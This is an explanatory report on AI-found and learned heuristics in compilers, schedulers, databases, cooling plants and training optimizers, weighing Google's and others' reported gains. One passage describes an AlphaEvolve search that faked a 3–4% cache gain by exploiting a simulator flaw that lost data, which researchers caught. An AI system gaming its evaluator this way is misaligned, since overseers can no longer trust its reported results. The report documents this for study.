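Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 8 cores and 160 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Borg would choose the first machine, leaving it with 4 cores and 16 GB free. Choosing the second would leave it with 4 cores and 144 GB free, and much of that memory might never be used.

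The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. The engineers then tested the winning rule on more recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and installed it across the fleet when it beat the existing rule. According to Google DeepMind, measurements after installation matched the simulation's results, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year.

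The engineers had good reasons to trust the rule. Borg first works out which machines can run the job, and the rule only ranks those, so even a bad rule could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. The formula is also short enough to read and debug. Google DeepMind said it chose the rule over one based on deep reinforcement learning partly for this reason and partly because it performed better, but gave no figures for the comparison.

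The 0.7% figure is the strongest of Google's results because it measures a whole live system rather than one component. But the white paper doesn't explain how the engineers separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. It also doesn't give the share of resources that was stranded before, so it is unclear whether the rule solved most of the problem or only a small part.

### The Gemini kernel

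The second saving came from a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, in this case a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. The matrices are too large for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. Small tiles waste time moving data, and tiles that are too large don't fit. The best size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. Engineers can test many sizes for every new shape, which interrupts their research, or write a rule that picks a size for any shape.

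AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on Google's TPU chips. The engineers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half for the search and kept the other half for testing. Changing the tile size doesn't change what the kernel calculates, so they did not have to worry that a fast candidate might be computing something else. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, and Google adopted the new rule. Google DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

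These two figures give a rough estimate of the kernel's share of training time. If that share was f and the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, the saving was f × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.187f. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives f ≈ 0.053, or about 5%. If "23% faster" meant that the kernel took 23% less time, the share would be about 4%. Rounding adds uncertainty, because a true saving anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% would round to 1%, so the share could be between about 3% and 8%.

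By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5% of the training time, which is also the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

### An attention kernel and a chip circuit

Google's other two results from 2025 are improvements to components, and Google reported no whole-system saving from either. One concerns FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve worked on a GPU version used to run an existing model at large scale. It edited the intermediate code that a compiler produces before generating machine instructions. Engineers rarely edit this code because it is hard to read and already highly optimized.

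The score was the running time of the kernel and the code around it. After each edit, an automatic test compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Google DeepMind presented this as a source of "future savings" and did not report how much faster the whole model would run.

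AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog description of a TPU arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it did. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly and included the change in an upcoming TPU.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that the software used later to turn such descriptions into physical circuits had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, although fixing a design earlier can make it easier to work on. The counterintuitive circuit that Jeff Dean praised in 2026 may be more valuable, but Google did not say how much area or power it saves.

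### What Google added in 2026

In its 2026 review, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had also improved Spanner, a database that Google runs across many data centres. Spanner first writes new data to storage in small sorted files and later merges these into larger ones, a process called compaction. Compaction makes reads faster but writes the same data several times. "Write amplification" is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount users asked to save.

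AlphaEvolve found compaction rules for Spanner that reduced write amplification by 20%. If saving 1 GB had previously meant writing 10 GB, it would now mean writing 8 GB. This reduces the load on the storage drives, but the saving for Spanner as a whole must be smaller, because a database also spends time reading, searching and communicating. Google did not say what the old rules were, or whether it measured the 20% in live use or in a test.

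Google gave more detail about its new rules for what a processor should discard when its cache is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) started from Mockingjay, the best rule known for a standard set of test programs. AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule, and a simulator measured how many instructions the processor would complete per clock cycle.

The researchers ran one two-day search on recordings of 11 Google workloads, which had received less attention from people than the standard test programs. The baseline was a simple rule that discards the data that has gone unused longest. With the processor also fetching data in advance, Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than this baseline, an earlier rule called SHiP was 2.9% faster, and the evolved rule was 8.2% faster. On the standard test programs, which researchers had been competing over for years, an 18-day search produced a smaller gain,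 0.9% over Mockingjay.

All of these results come from a simulator, and no one has reported building the rules into a chip. The final test used longer recordings of the same 11 workloads, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work on other workloads.

An early search also produced a false result, in which a rule seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%. The simulator lost data that skipped the cache on its way to main memory, and the rule gained speed by making this happen. The simulator had a check against this, but the compiler removed it to make the program run faster. Gupta and colleagues discovered the problem and also had to check by hand whether the final rules were realistic for hardware. The two days cover only the search, not this checking. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve has also rewritten a compiler's optimization rules.

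### Customers' claims

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains, so customers define and measure their own improvements. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collected statements from early users, including these:

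- The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks.
- FM Logistic improved warehouse routes by 10.4% over rules it had already optimized, which saves its staff more than 15,000 km of travel.
- Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, improved key measures of forecasting accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by more than 90%, in early tests on benchmark data.
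- The software company JetBrains made its programming tools 15–20% faster. Its engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release.

These statements appeared in Google's marketing, which probably would not have featured a company whose trial had failed. The figures also vary. Google DeepMind credited the advertising company WPP with accuracy gains of 10%, while WPP's data scientist gave a range of 5–10% depending on the use. Still, it is unlikely that such different companies were all mistaken in reporting some improvement.

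### Who measured what

| Result | Reported gain | Who measured it, and where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google, across its fleet | In use |
| Gemini tiling rule | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Google, on TPUs | In use |
| Attention kernel | Kernel 32% faster | Google, on GPUs | Use not reported |
| TPU circuit, 2025 | No figure | Google's designers checked correctness | Included in a chip design |
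| Spanner compaction | 20% less write amplification | Google, conditions not given | Reported as an improvement to Spanner |
| Cache rule | 5.3 percentage points over the best earlier rule | Google and the University of California, Berkeley, in a simulator | Simulation only |
| Customers' programs | Various | The customers | Varies |

No outside group has published a measurement of the savings in Google's data centres. Other accounts, such as Google Cloud's post offering AlphaEvolve to businesses, repeat the same figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%. An outsider would need access to Google's fleet to check the 0.7% and to Gemini's training runs to check the 23% and 1%.

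Outsiders have been able to test AlphaEvolve's method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that followed it, and others have appeared since. One such system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. This makes it more plausible that such a search could find a good scheduling rule, but it is not evidence for the 0.7% saving Google reports.

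Google did not report the failed attempts, the computing used or the hours people spent on the infrastructure results, the same details Davis found missing for the mathematical problems. Without the number of failures, an engineer elsewhere can't tell whether AlphaEvolve succeeded on 4 components out of 5 or 4 out of 100, and so can't judge how likely it is to be useful. The time it saved is also uncertain, because the white paper compares days of automatic search on the Gemini kernel with "several months" of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same week, compares them with "weeks".

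People may spend considerable time working with AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind said that it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people used AlphaEvolve in mathematics, experts put in "significant effort over many months" to discover which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, since a first attempt may be quick to set up even if a good one takes much longer.

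A later project shows that more openness is possible. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, improved programs that calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. They reported that the search ran on 100 TPUs and found its improvements within 24 hours, or at most 2,400 chip-hours. They described their tests, linked to code for their main result and explained that a programmer reviews the best program before adding it to the library. One important operation now takes 4 milliseconds instead of 10. The largest single improvement came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats.

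### A small share of a very large fleet

A saving of 0.7% is worth far more to Google than to most companies. Suppose a company has a million machines that each cost $5,000 a year to own and run. Recovering 0.7% of their capacity is like adding 7,000 machines, worth $35 million a year. A new scheduling formula costs almost nothing to install. A company with 100 such machines would gain the equivalent of 0.7 of a machine, worth $3,500 a year, which might not pay for an engineer's week of work on the evaluator.

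The same saving is small compared with how fast demand for computing can grow. If a company's needs doubled every year, 0.7% more capacity would cover less than four days of growth. A 1% cut in training time shortens a 100-day run by one day. Both improvements last as long as the rules behind them stay useful, but they don't grow from year to year, so any effect on the pace of AI progress would depend on finding many more.

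## Learned rules in compilers, databases and data-centre cooling

AI can replace a heuristic in two ways. Engineers can train a model, usually a neural network, and run it inside the system whenever a decision comes up, or they can use AI beforehand to write a new rule as ordinary code, which they can read and edit. Google took the second approach for Borg when it chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula over a rule based on deep reinforcement learning. Compiler engineers have tried both approaches, while databases and cooling plants have mostly used trained models.

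Dwivedula and colleagues list the drawbacks of running a model inside a system: the model's behaviour is hard to inspect, it is complicated to train and install, each decision takes computing time, and a bad decision may be unsafe. Some settings barely allow it. Code that controls network traffic inside the Linux kernel, for example, has to avoid floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks normally use. But a model can combine more information than a person could easily fit into a handwritten rule.

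### Neural networks in the LLVM compiler

Compilers rely on heuristics for inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Suppose only one place in a program calls a function of 50 instructions. Inlining it removes the call, and the compiler can then delete the original, so the program shrinks. If ten places call the function, inlining it everywhere adds ten copies and deletes one, so the program normally grows by about 450 instructions. It may still shrink if the compiler can simplify the copies. For example, if a function prints a report only when a setting is on, the compiler can remove almost all of the copy wherever it knows the setting is off. Each decision also affects later ones, because inlining a call makes the calling function larger.

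LLVM's handwritten heuristic decides whether to inline a call by comparing the estimated cost of the inlined code with a threshold, which varies according to rules that engineers have tuned for years. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced this heuristic with a small neural network. For each call, the network takes 11 numbers, such as how many places use the function, and decides whether to inline it. Nobody knows the right decision for an individual call, so the researchers trained the network by trial and error. They repeatedly compiled parts of an internal Google search application, measured the size of the result and adjusted the network.

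The trained network made the application's machine code 4.95% smaller than LLVM's heuristic did at the compiler's strongest size-reduction setting. A deeper network, trained by a different method, saved 5.94%, but training it took about 60 times as much computing. Savings reached 7% on other programs. The same networks saved somewhat less four months later, after both the programs and the compiler had changed.

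A bad inlining decision by the network can make the compiled program larger or slower to compile, but not incorrect, because the same LLVM code does the inlining whether the network or the old heuristic decides. Trofin and colleagues capped code growth to limit these effects, and engineers can switch back to the old heuristic for a file that causes problems. The network doesn't learn while the compiler is in use, so the same source code always produces the same program. Running the network added about 1% to total compile time.

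Google also trained a network for register allocation. A processor can calculate only with values in its registers, and it has few of them. When they are full, the compiler has to choose a value to move to memory, and moving it out and back takes extra instructions. Qian and Trofin (2022) report in *MLGO* that a network that makes this choice let large data-centre applications answer 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. The gain persisted for months after installation.

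According to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, Google began using the inlining network in its Fuchsia operating system in about 2020 and in Chrome on Android in mid-2022, and it used the register network for Search and the Bigtable database from 2022. Qian and Trofin report a size saving of 6.3% for Fuchsia's C++ code and a usual range of 3% to 7%. The largest size saving seen at Google was 20%, according to *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022). In October 2025, Chen and colleagues listed inlining for size as still in production in mobile Chrome, Fuchsia and the Google Search app for Android.

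The method has lasted but hasn't spread far within the compiler. LLVM's *Machine Learning* guide lists learned replacements for only these two of the compiler's many heuristics. The method also needs maintenance. Grossman (2025), in *Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis*, proposed removing part of MLGO's training code that developers still had to maintain, although nobody had used it for a couple of years.

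### Rewriting the compiler's rules as code

Magellan, which Google and its partners described in 2026, uses AlphaEvolve to write compiler heuristics in C++. The language model proposes the logic and leaves the numerical constants to a separate tuning program, which tries different values. Magellan rebuilds LLVM with the new heuristic, compiles a large program and measures the result. Over 65% of the candidates were invalid when the language model had to supply both the logic and the constants, compared with 13% when the tuner was used.

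For inlining, Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, Chen and colleagues had a rule that made the search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's heuristic did. With the tuner, Magellan passed 5% in about five hours. The published rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the handwritten one, which is longer partly because it also has to support optimizing for speed. The new rule inlines nearly every function with fewer than 10 instructions, and functions with up to 150 if they are called from only one place. For other functions, it raises its size limit when the call passes in constants, since these often allow the inlined copy to be simplified.

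Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average. The neural network already in use reduced it by 8.52%, although it was about two years old and had not been retrained. Switching a program from the network to the rule would therefore shrink it by only about another 0.3%. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve's work on compilers had reduced the storage that software needs by nearly 9%. This is probably the Magellan result, in which case Google could already have had most of the reduction from MLGO. The evolved rule's main advantage is that engineers can maintain it like any other code.

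Making programs faster was much harder than making them smaller. Size can be measured quickly and exactly, but measuring speed requires running a realistic program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Magellan's inlining rules stopped improving while still 2.4% slower than LLVM's. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from scratch, also failed to beat LLVM in about a week. It beat LLVM by 0.61%, measured on Clang, LLVM's own compiler for C and C++, only after Chen and colleagues gave it the older model's best rule as a starting point. For register allocation, Magellan produced a rule that gives every value the same priority, which was only 0.15% slower than LLVM's elaborate ordering on a production search workload.

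*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Magellan to evolve a rule for placing code in memory. A processor wastes less time fetching instructions if code that runs together is stored together. Existing tools rearrange code within each function and move busy functions closer to each other. The evolved rule also splits functions up and interleaves their pieces. In Clang, parts of two functions that often run together were 24 MB apart in the original program. The existing tool reduced the gap to 25 KB, and the evolved rule reduced it to 0.2 KB. With the evolved rule, Clang ran 1.6% faster than with the best existing method for arranging code within functions.

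The same rule worked on two smaller programs but made no difference to Google Search. After the researchers tuned its constants for Search, it improved performance by 0.23%. Most tests couldn't detect so small a gain, but the researchers had chosen training programs whose speed varied by less than 0.05% between runs, so that the search for rules wouldn't select one because of random variation. The result also suggests that a discovered rule's logic may carry over to a new program even when its constants don't.

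Trofin and colleagues had rejected tuning as a general solution because settings that suit one program often don't suit the next. *CATWILD* describes a system that avoids this problem by tuning the compiler's settings for individual machine-learning jobs on Google's TPUs. This takes repeated computing but doesn't depend on settings transferring between programs, and Google has used the system across its fleet. In LLVM's *Toward Evolvable Compilers* (2025), the developers of the evolved rules said they planned to contribute them to the public compilers.

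### An index that predicts

A database index lets the database find a record without reading the whole table. The usual kind, the B-tree, narrows the range of positions where the record could be in a series of steps. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this amounts to predicting a position from a key, which a machine-learning model could also do.

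Take ten keys in sorted order, and predict each one's position by subtracting 100, dividing by 10 and rounding down.

| Key | 103 | 108 | 117 | 135 | 142 | 146 | 151 | 174 | 188 | 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Predicted position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The prediction is never wrong by more than one place, and the index stores that figure as its error bound. To find key 151, the index predicts position 5 and searches positions 4 to 6. This saves little work with ten keys. But with 100 million keys, a binary search, which halves the range at each step, takes about 27 steps to find one key, and only 8 if a model has already narrowed the position to within 100 places either way. A poor model widens the search range and slows the lookup, but doesn't make the index return the wrong record.

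The model has to run very quickly. In Kraska and colleagues' first attempt, a neural network took about 80,000 nanoseconds to make one prediction, while a B-tree took about 300 for the whole lookup. Much of the network's time was overhead from general-purpose machine-learning software. They replaced the single network with a hierarchy of small models, in which the first model's rough prediction determines which more specialized model runs next. The new version was up to 70% faster than B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory. These tests covered only data that did not change.

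Critics objected that there was no public code and no common test. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues supplied both in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020). On four real data sets, learned indexes gave a better combination of speed and memory use than several well-tuned conventional ones. The benchmark was not independent, because Kraska was one of the researchers, and it again covered only reading. It corrected one claim in the original paper, finding that learned indexes owed their speed more to making fewer fetches from slow memory than to avoiding "if" decisions in the code.

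### The trouble with new records

Adding a record can make the predictions less accurate. If key 120 is added to the table above, every later key moves up one position, which puts key 151 at position 7, outside the range the index would search. Later designs handle this in several ways, such as leaving empty slots between keys and rebuilding part of the index when it gets too full.

*Synchronized Rebuilds* (Namuganga and Bindschaedler, 2026) tested 13 indexes, nine of them learned, in more than 4,000 runs. With mostly reads and a single thread (one stream of work), the learned index ALEX handled 3.51 million operations a second on one data set, compared with 1.12 million for a B-tree and 1.63 million for ART, both conventional indexes. As the table grew from 50 million to 200 million keys, ALEX lost a quarter of its speed, while ART lost none. On map data, ART was faster at almost every size.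 With 32 threads and an even mix of reads and writes, ART averaged 44.6 million operations a second and the multi-threaded version of ALEX averaged 27.8 million.

That version also has a slow worst case. It starts with every section of the index 70% full and rebuilds a section when it reaches 80%. If new keys are spread evenly, all the sections reach 80% together, after the index has grown by a seventh. Each rebuilt section is left 60% full, so the next burst of rebuilding comes after the index grows by another third. An index loaded with 100 million keys therefore has bursts at about 114, 152 and 203 million keys. During a burst, the slowest insertion took 7.7 milliseconds, as long as some 15,000 ordinary lookups. B-trees have similar bursts, but they split pages of a few dozen entries, while ALEX copies sections of up to 32,768.

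Namuganga and Bindschaedler removed most of the delays with two old techniques. New keys go into a small temporary buffer while a section is being rebuilt, and separate threads do the rebuilding. With 16 threads and four more for rebuilding, the number of insertions slower than 100 microseconds fell from 71,367 to 4,315 out of 300 million, with no loss of overall speed.

Losing data is more serious than delay. Three of the five learned indexes designed for many threads either lost keys or stopped making progress under stress. The released version of one lost up to 92% of a sample of keys when new keys fell outside the range it had been built for. A substitute for a missing mathematical routine may have contributed to the failures of the other two. Ordinary programming errors can cause the same failures, so the prediction method was not necessarily at fault, but users have had decades longer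 to find such errors in B-trees. The standard benchmark doesn't check that inserted keys are still there.

Some databases, such as Bigtable, avoid updates by putting new records in separate files that never change. In 2020, Google engineers added a learned index to Bigtable and reported faster reads for the database as a whole. This result is more encouraging than a test of an index alone, though it doesn't show wide adoption. Six years later, according to Namuganga and Bindschaedler, a leading benchmark still rated the best learned index for many threads as only "almost ready" for use.

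### Choosing how to answer a query

A database user asks for a result, such as all orders from customers in Malta, and the query optimizer decides how to get it. It could find the Maltese customers first and look up each one's orders, or read the whole order table once and match it against the list of customers. The first plan is much better if there are 50 such customers and may be much worse if there are 5 million. Optimizers estimate these numbers from stored statistics and often get them badly wrong.

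Neo, which Ryan Marcus and colleagues introduced in 2019, used a neural network to build query plans. The network predicted how fast the best completed version of a partly built plan would run, and a search extended the most promising ones. Neo learned first from plans made by the open-source database PostgreSQL, then from the measured running times of its own plans. In its developers' tests, it eventually matched commercial optimizers and sometimes beat them. But it needed a lot of training, and users had to wait for its bad plans to finish while it learned.

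The same group's next system, Bao, left the existing optimizer in place. It has the optimizer produce several plans, each with certain methods switched off, such as looking up matching records one at a time. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao usually runs the one with the shortest predicted time, occasionally trying another to learn more. Both systems always return correct answers because every plan they consider is valid, but a bad choice can make a query take minutes instead of seconds. Bao limits that risk by choosing only among plans that a conventional optimizer has produced.

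Learned query optimizers did worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023), in *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, found that researchers had split queries between training and testing differently, which affected the results. When all the optimizers were tested under the same procedure, PostgreSQL's ordinary optimizer beat the learned ones in almost all experiments.

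Microsoft nevertheless put a cautious system related to Bao into production for SCOPE, its internal system for very large data-processing jobs. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes a system that changes a single optimizer rule for a recurring job and tests the change offline before using it. The developers gave up some possible gains to avoid sudden slowdowns. The system was on by default when the paper was published. It suits SCOPE because many SCOPE jobs recur with little change.

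### Cooling Google's data centres

In a cooling plant, heuristics set the pump speeds, fan speeds and water temperature. These settings interact. Colder water, for instance, lets the fans run more slowly but makes the chillers use more power.

In 2016, DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records from Google's data centres to predict how efficiently a building would run with different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid settings likely to push either past safe limits. Human operators carried out its recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, also reported a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead", the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers need.

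The 40% saving is a share of cooling energy and the 15% saving is a share of all non-computing energy, not of the whole electricity bill. Suppose a data centre uses 112 units of energy, 100 for its computers and 12 for everything else. Cutting the 12 by 15% saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the total. If those 1.8 units are also 40% of the cooling energy, cooling had been using 4.5 units. The published evidence was a graph of a one-day test. Efficiency improved when the recommendations were switched on and worsened when they were switched off. Switching within a day keeps the equipment and season the same, but a one-day test is weak evidence of the savings over a year.

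Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and chose the best one within its safety limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the safeguards. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Both the AI system and the plant's local controller checked each action against limits set by the operators, who could take over at any time. If the connection failed, the plant went back to its ordinary rules. The limits were deliberately narrow, which ruled out some savings.

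The reported saving in the energy needed to remove a given amount of heat, compared with records from before the change, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Measuring energy per unit of heat removed accounts for a busier data centre but not for the weather, because removing the same heat takes less energy on a cold day. When the comparison is with past records, savings from new equipment or better maintenance can also look like an effect of the software.

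### Trials in other buildings

DeepMind later tried a similar method outside Google with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. They alternated between the learned controller and Trane's existing rules and compared periods with similar weather and demand for cooling. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with past records, where cooler weather or lower demand could be mistaken for savings from the controller. The savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the sites and the rules being replaced were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the measurement method alone.

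More recent systems avoid learning by trial and error on live equipment. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot at its own data centres. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on existing records and tested it for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. It saved 14% to 21% of the cooling system's energy without breaking any operating limit. The two energy savings are not comparable, because Meta's figure covers only fans, which are one part of a cooling system.

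### Why some rules stayed in use

Most of the learned rules that reached regular use still rely on a conventional mechanism for correctness or safety. LLVM's own code still carries out the inlining, and a cooling plant's own controller can still reject an instruction. An updatable learned index stores the data as well as predicting its location, so a fault in it can lose records. This is probably one reason why learned rules came into use sooner in compilers than in databases, even though learned indexes had larger gains in their early tests.

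A guarantee of correct results was not enough to make a learned optimizer acceptable, since Neo had one too. It also matters how much harm a single mistake can do. A poor inlining decision adds a few bytes to a program that contains thousands of other decisions, most of them good, while a poor query plan can delay a user for an hour. Microsoft made its optimizer acceptable by changing less and testing first. In compilers, such testing is easy before release because developers can measure the finished program, and anyone can restore the old heuristic.

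The third advantage was that the same organization paid for the work and collected the savings. Google develops the compiler's learned rules and compiles its own software with them, so small percentage gains are worthwhile, as they are for the Borg rule. Other LLVM users have to choose to include MLGO when they build the compiler. Readable code is easier to adopt, because a rule like Magellan's can go into the compiler without any machine-learning software. But Google kept an unreadable network in Chrome for years, so readability wasn't necessary there, though it was convenient.

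## Learned optimizers and reinforcement learning rules

An optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers during training, affects every network it trains, and some of those training runs are among the most expensive computing jobs in the world. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) put pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, at over 95% of the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. An optimizer that needed half as many steps would cut the total training cost almost in half, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain far less than it does for a faster sorting routine. The greater obstacle is transfer to large networks, because a search can practically test its candidates only on small ones.

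### What an optimizer does with a gradient

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program measures its error as a single number, the loss. The program then calculates a gradient g for each weight w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer turns these gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, uses

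w ← w − αg,

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A single learning rate works badly when gradients differ greatly in size. With α = 0.001, a weight whose gradient is 100 moves by 0.1, while a weight whose gradient is 0.01 moves by only 0.00001. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, corrects for this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

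- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − αm/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly the averages change, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the two gradients stay at 100 and 0.01, m/√v is close to 1 for both weights, and each moves by about 0.001 per step. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero but v does not, so Adam takes small steps. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step by adding −αλw to the update, where λ sets the strength of this "weight decay".

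### Why learning an optimizer is expensive

In meta-learning, the learning rule has its own parameters, θ. The inner loop trains networks with the rule, and the outer loop adjusts θ to lower those networks' loss. The outer loop may get feedback only once every 10,000 batches, whereas ordinary training gets it from every batch. Stopping the inner loop early saves computation but favours rules that make fast progress at first and then stall.

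Long inner loops also make the outer loop unstable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the final weights depend on θ through every earlier step, so the gradient for θ contains a product with one factor for each step. Over 1,000 steps, this product would be about 21,000 if every factor were 1.01, but about 0.00004 if every factor were 0.99. A tiny change to the rule can therefore have an enormous effect or almost none. Evolution strategies avoid calculating this gradient. They train a network with each of many slightly different versions of θ, then move θ towards the versions that ended with a lower loss. This smooths out the sensitivity but takes many more training runs.

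### VeLO, an optimizer that is a neural network

In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small neural network with a memory as the optimizer. It handled each weight separately, so the same network could train models of different sizes. At Google, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach on a far larger scale. A tiny network calculates the change to each weight, and a larger one sets the tiny network's parameters for each block of weights. The larger network receives the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and has learned to use them to set its own learning-rate schedule.

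Researchers meta-trained the learned optimizer VeLO on a wide variety of small tasks, using 1,000 to 4,000 chips around the world for about four weeks, a total of about 4,000 TPU-months. They tested it on 83 tasks, each of which could run on one chip in under an hour. VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and more than four times as fast on about half.

Metz and colleagues also reported that VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. Few of the models used in its meta-training were even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than an untuned version of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. Its performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. Its meta-training included no reinforcement learning,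 and in one test a simulated four-legged robot learned to stand still instead of walking.

An independent test by Rezk and colleagues was less favourable, even at moderate sizes. They ran VeLO and five standard optimizers on four tasks from a public benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task, although the standard optimizers were left at their default settings. VeLO's developers had said it needed no tuning, but users have to specify the length of the run in advance. Entering 75% of the available time instead of 100% made VeLO reach the training target on an advertising task but miss it on a molecular task.

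### Lion, an optimizer in a few lines

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer written as a short program. They started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a series of simple calculations. In each cycle, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one and changed the copy at random, such as by inserting a calculation, deleting one or altering a constant. The changed copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. Starting from AdamW mattered, because the best of 2 million random programs the team tried was still far worse than AdamW.

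Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. The search skipped invalid programs and detected when two programs did the same calculation, which cut the computation needed about tenfold. It still used about 3,000 TPU-days. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a newer search that avoids many invalid programs by using a restricted language with rules about which calculations can be combined.

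Scores on the small tasks were a poor guide to performance on larger ones. As a search continued, its best programs often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times as large. In half of 50 searches, this happened early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of increasingly large tasks and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline. They then removed calculations that made little difference. One surviving program divided m by √(m²), a roundabout way of finding the sign of m, so they replaced this with a single sign function. The result was Lion:

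| Line | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 0.9m + 0.1g | Combine the running average with the new gradient |
| 2 | u = sign(u) | Keep only the direction, as +1, −1 or 0 |
| 3 | m = 0.99m + 0.01g | Update the running average for the next step |
| 4 | d = λw | Calculate the weight decay |
| 5 | u = u + d | Add it to the update |
| 6 | u = αu | Multiply by the learning rate |

The training program then subtracts u from w. Suppose m is 0.5 and a new gradient of −6 arrives. Line 1 gives 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, and line 2 turns this into −1, so the weight goes up by α, apart from the decay. Line 3 changes m only to 0.435, so a single large gradient can reverse the next step without erasing much of the gradient history stored in m.

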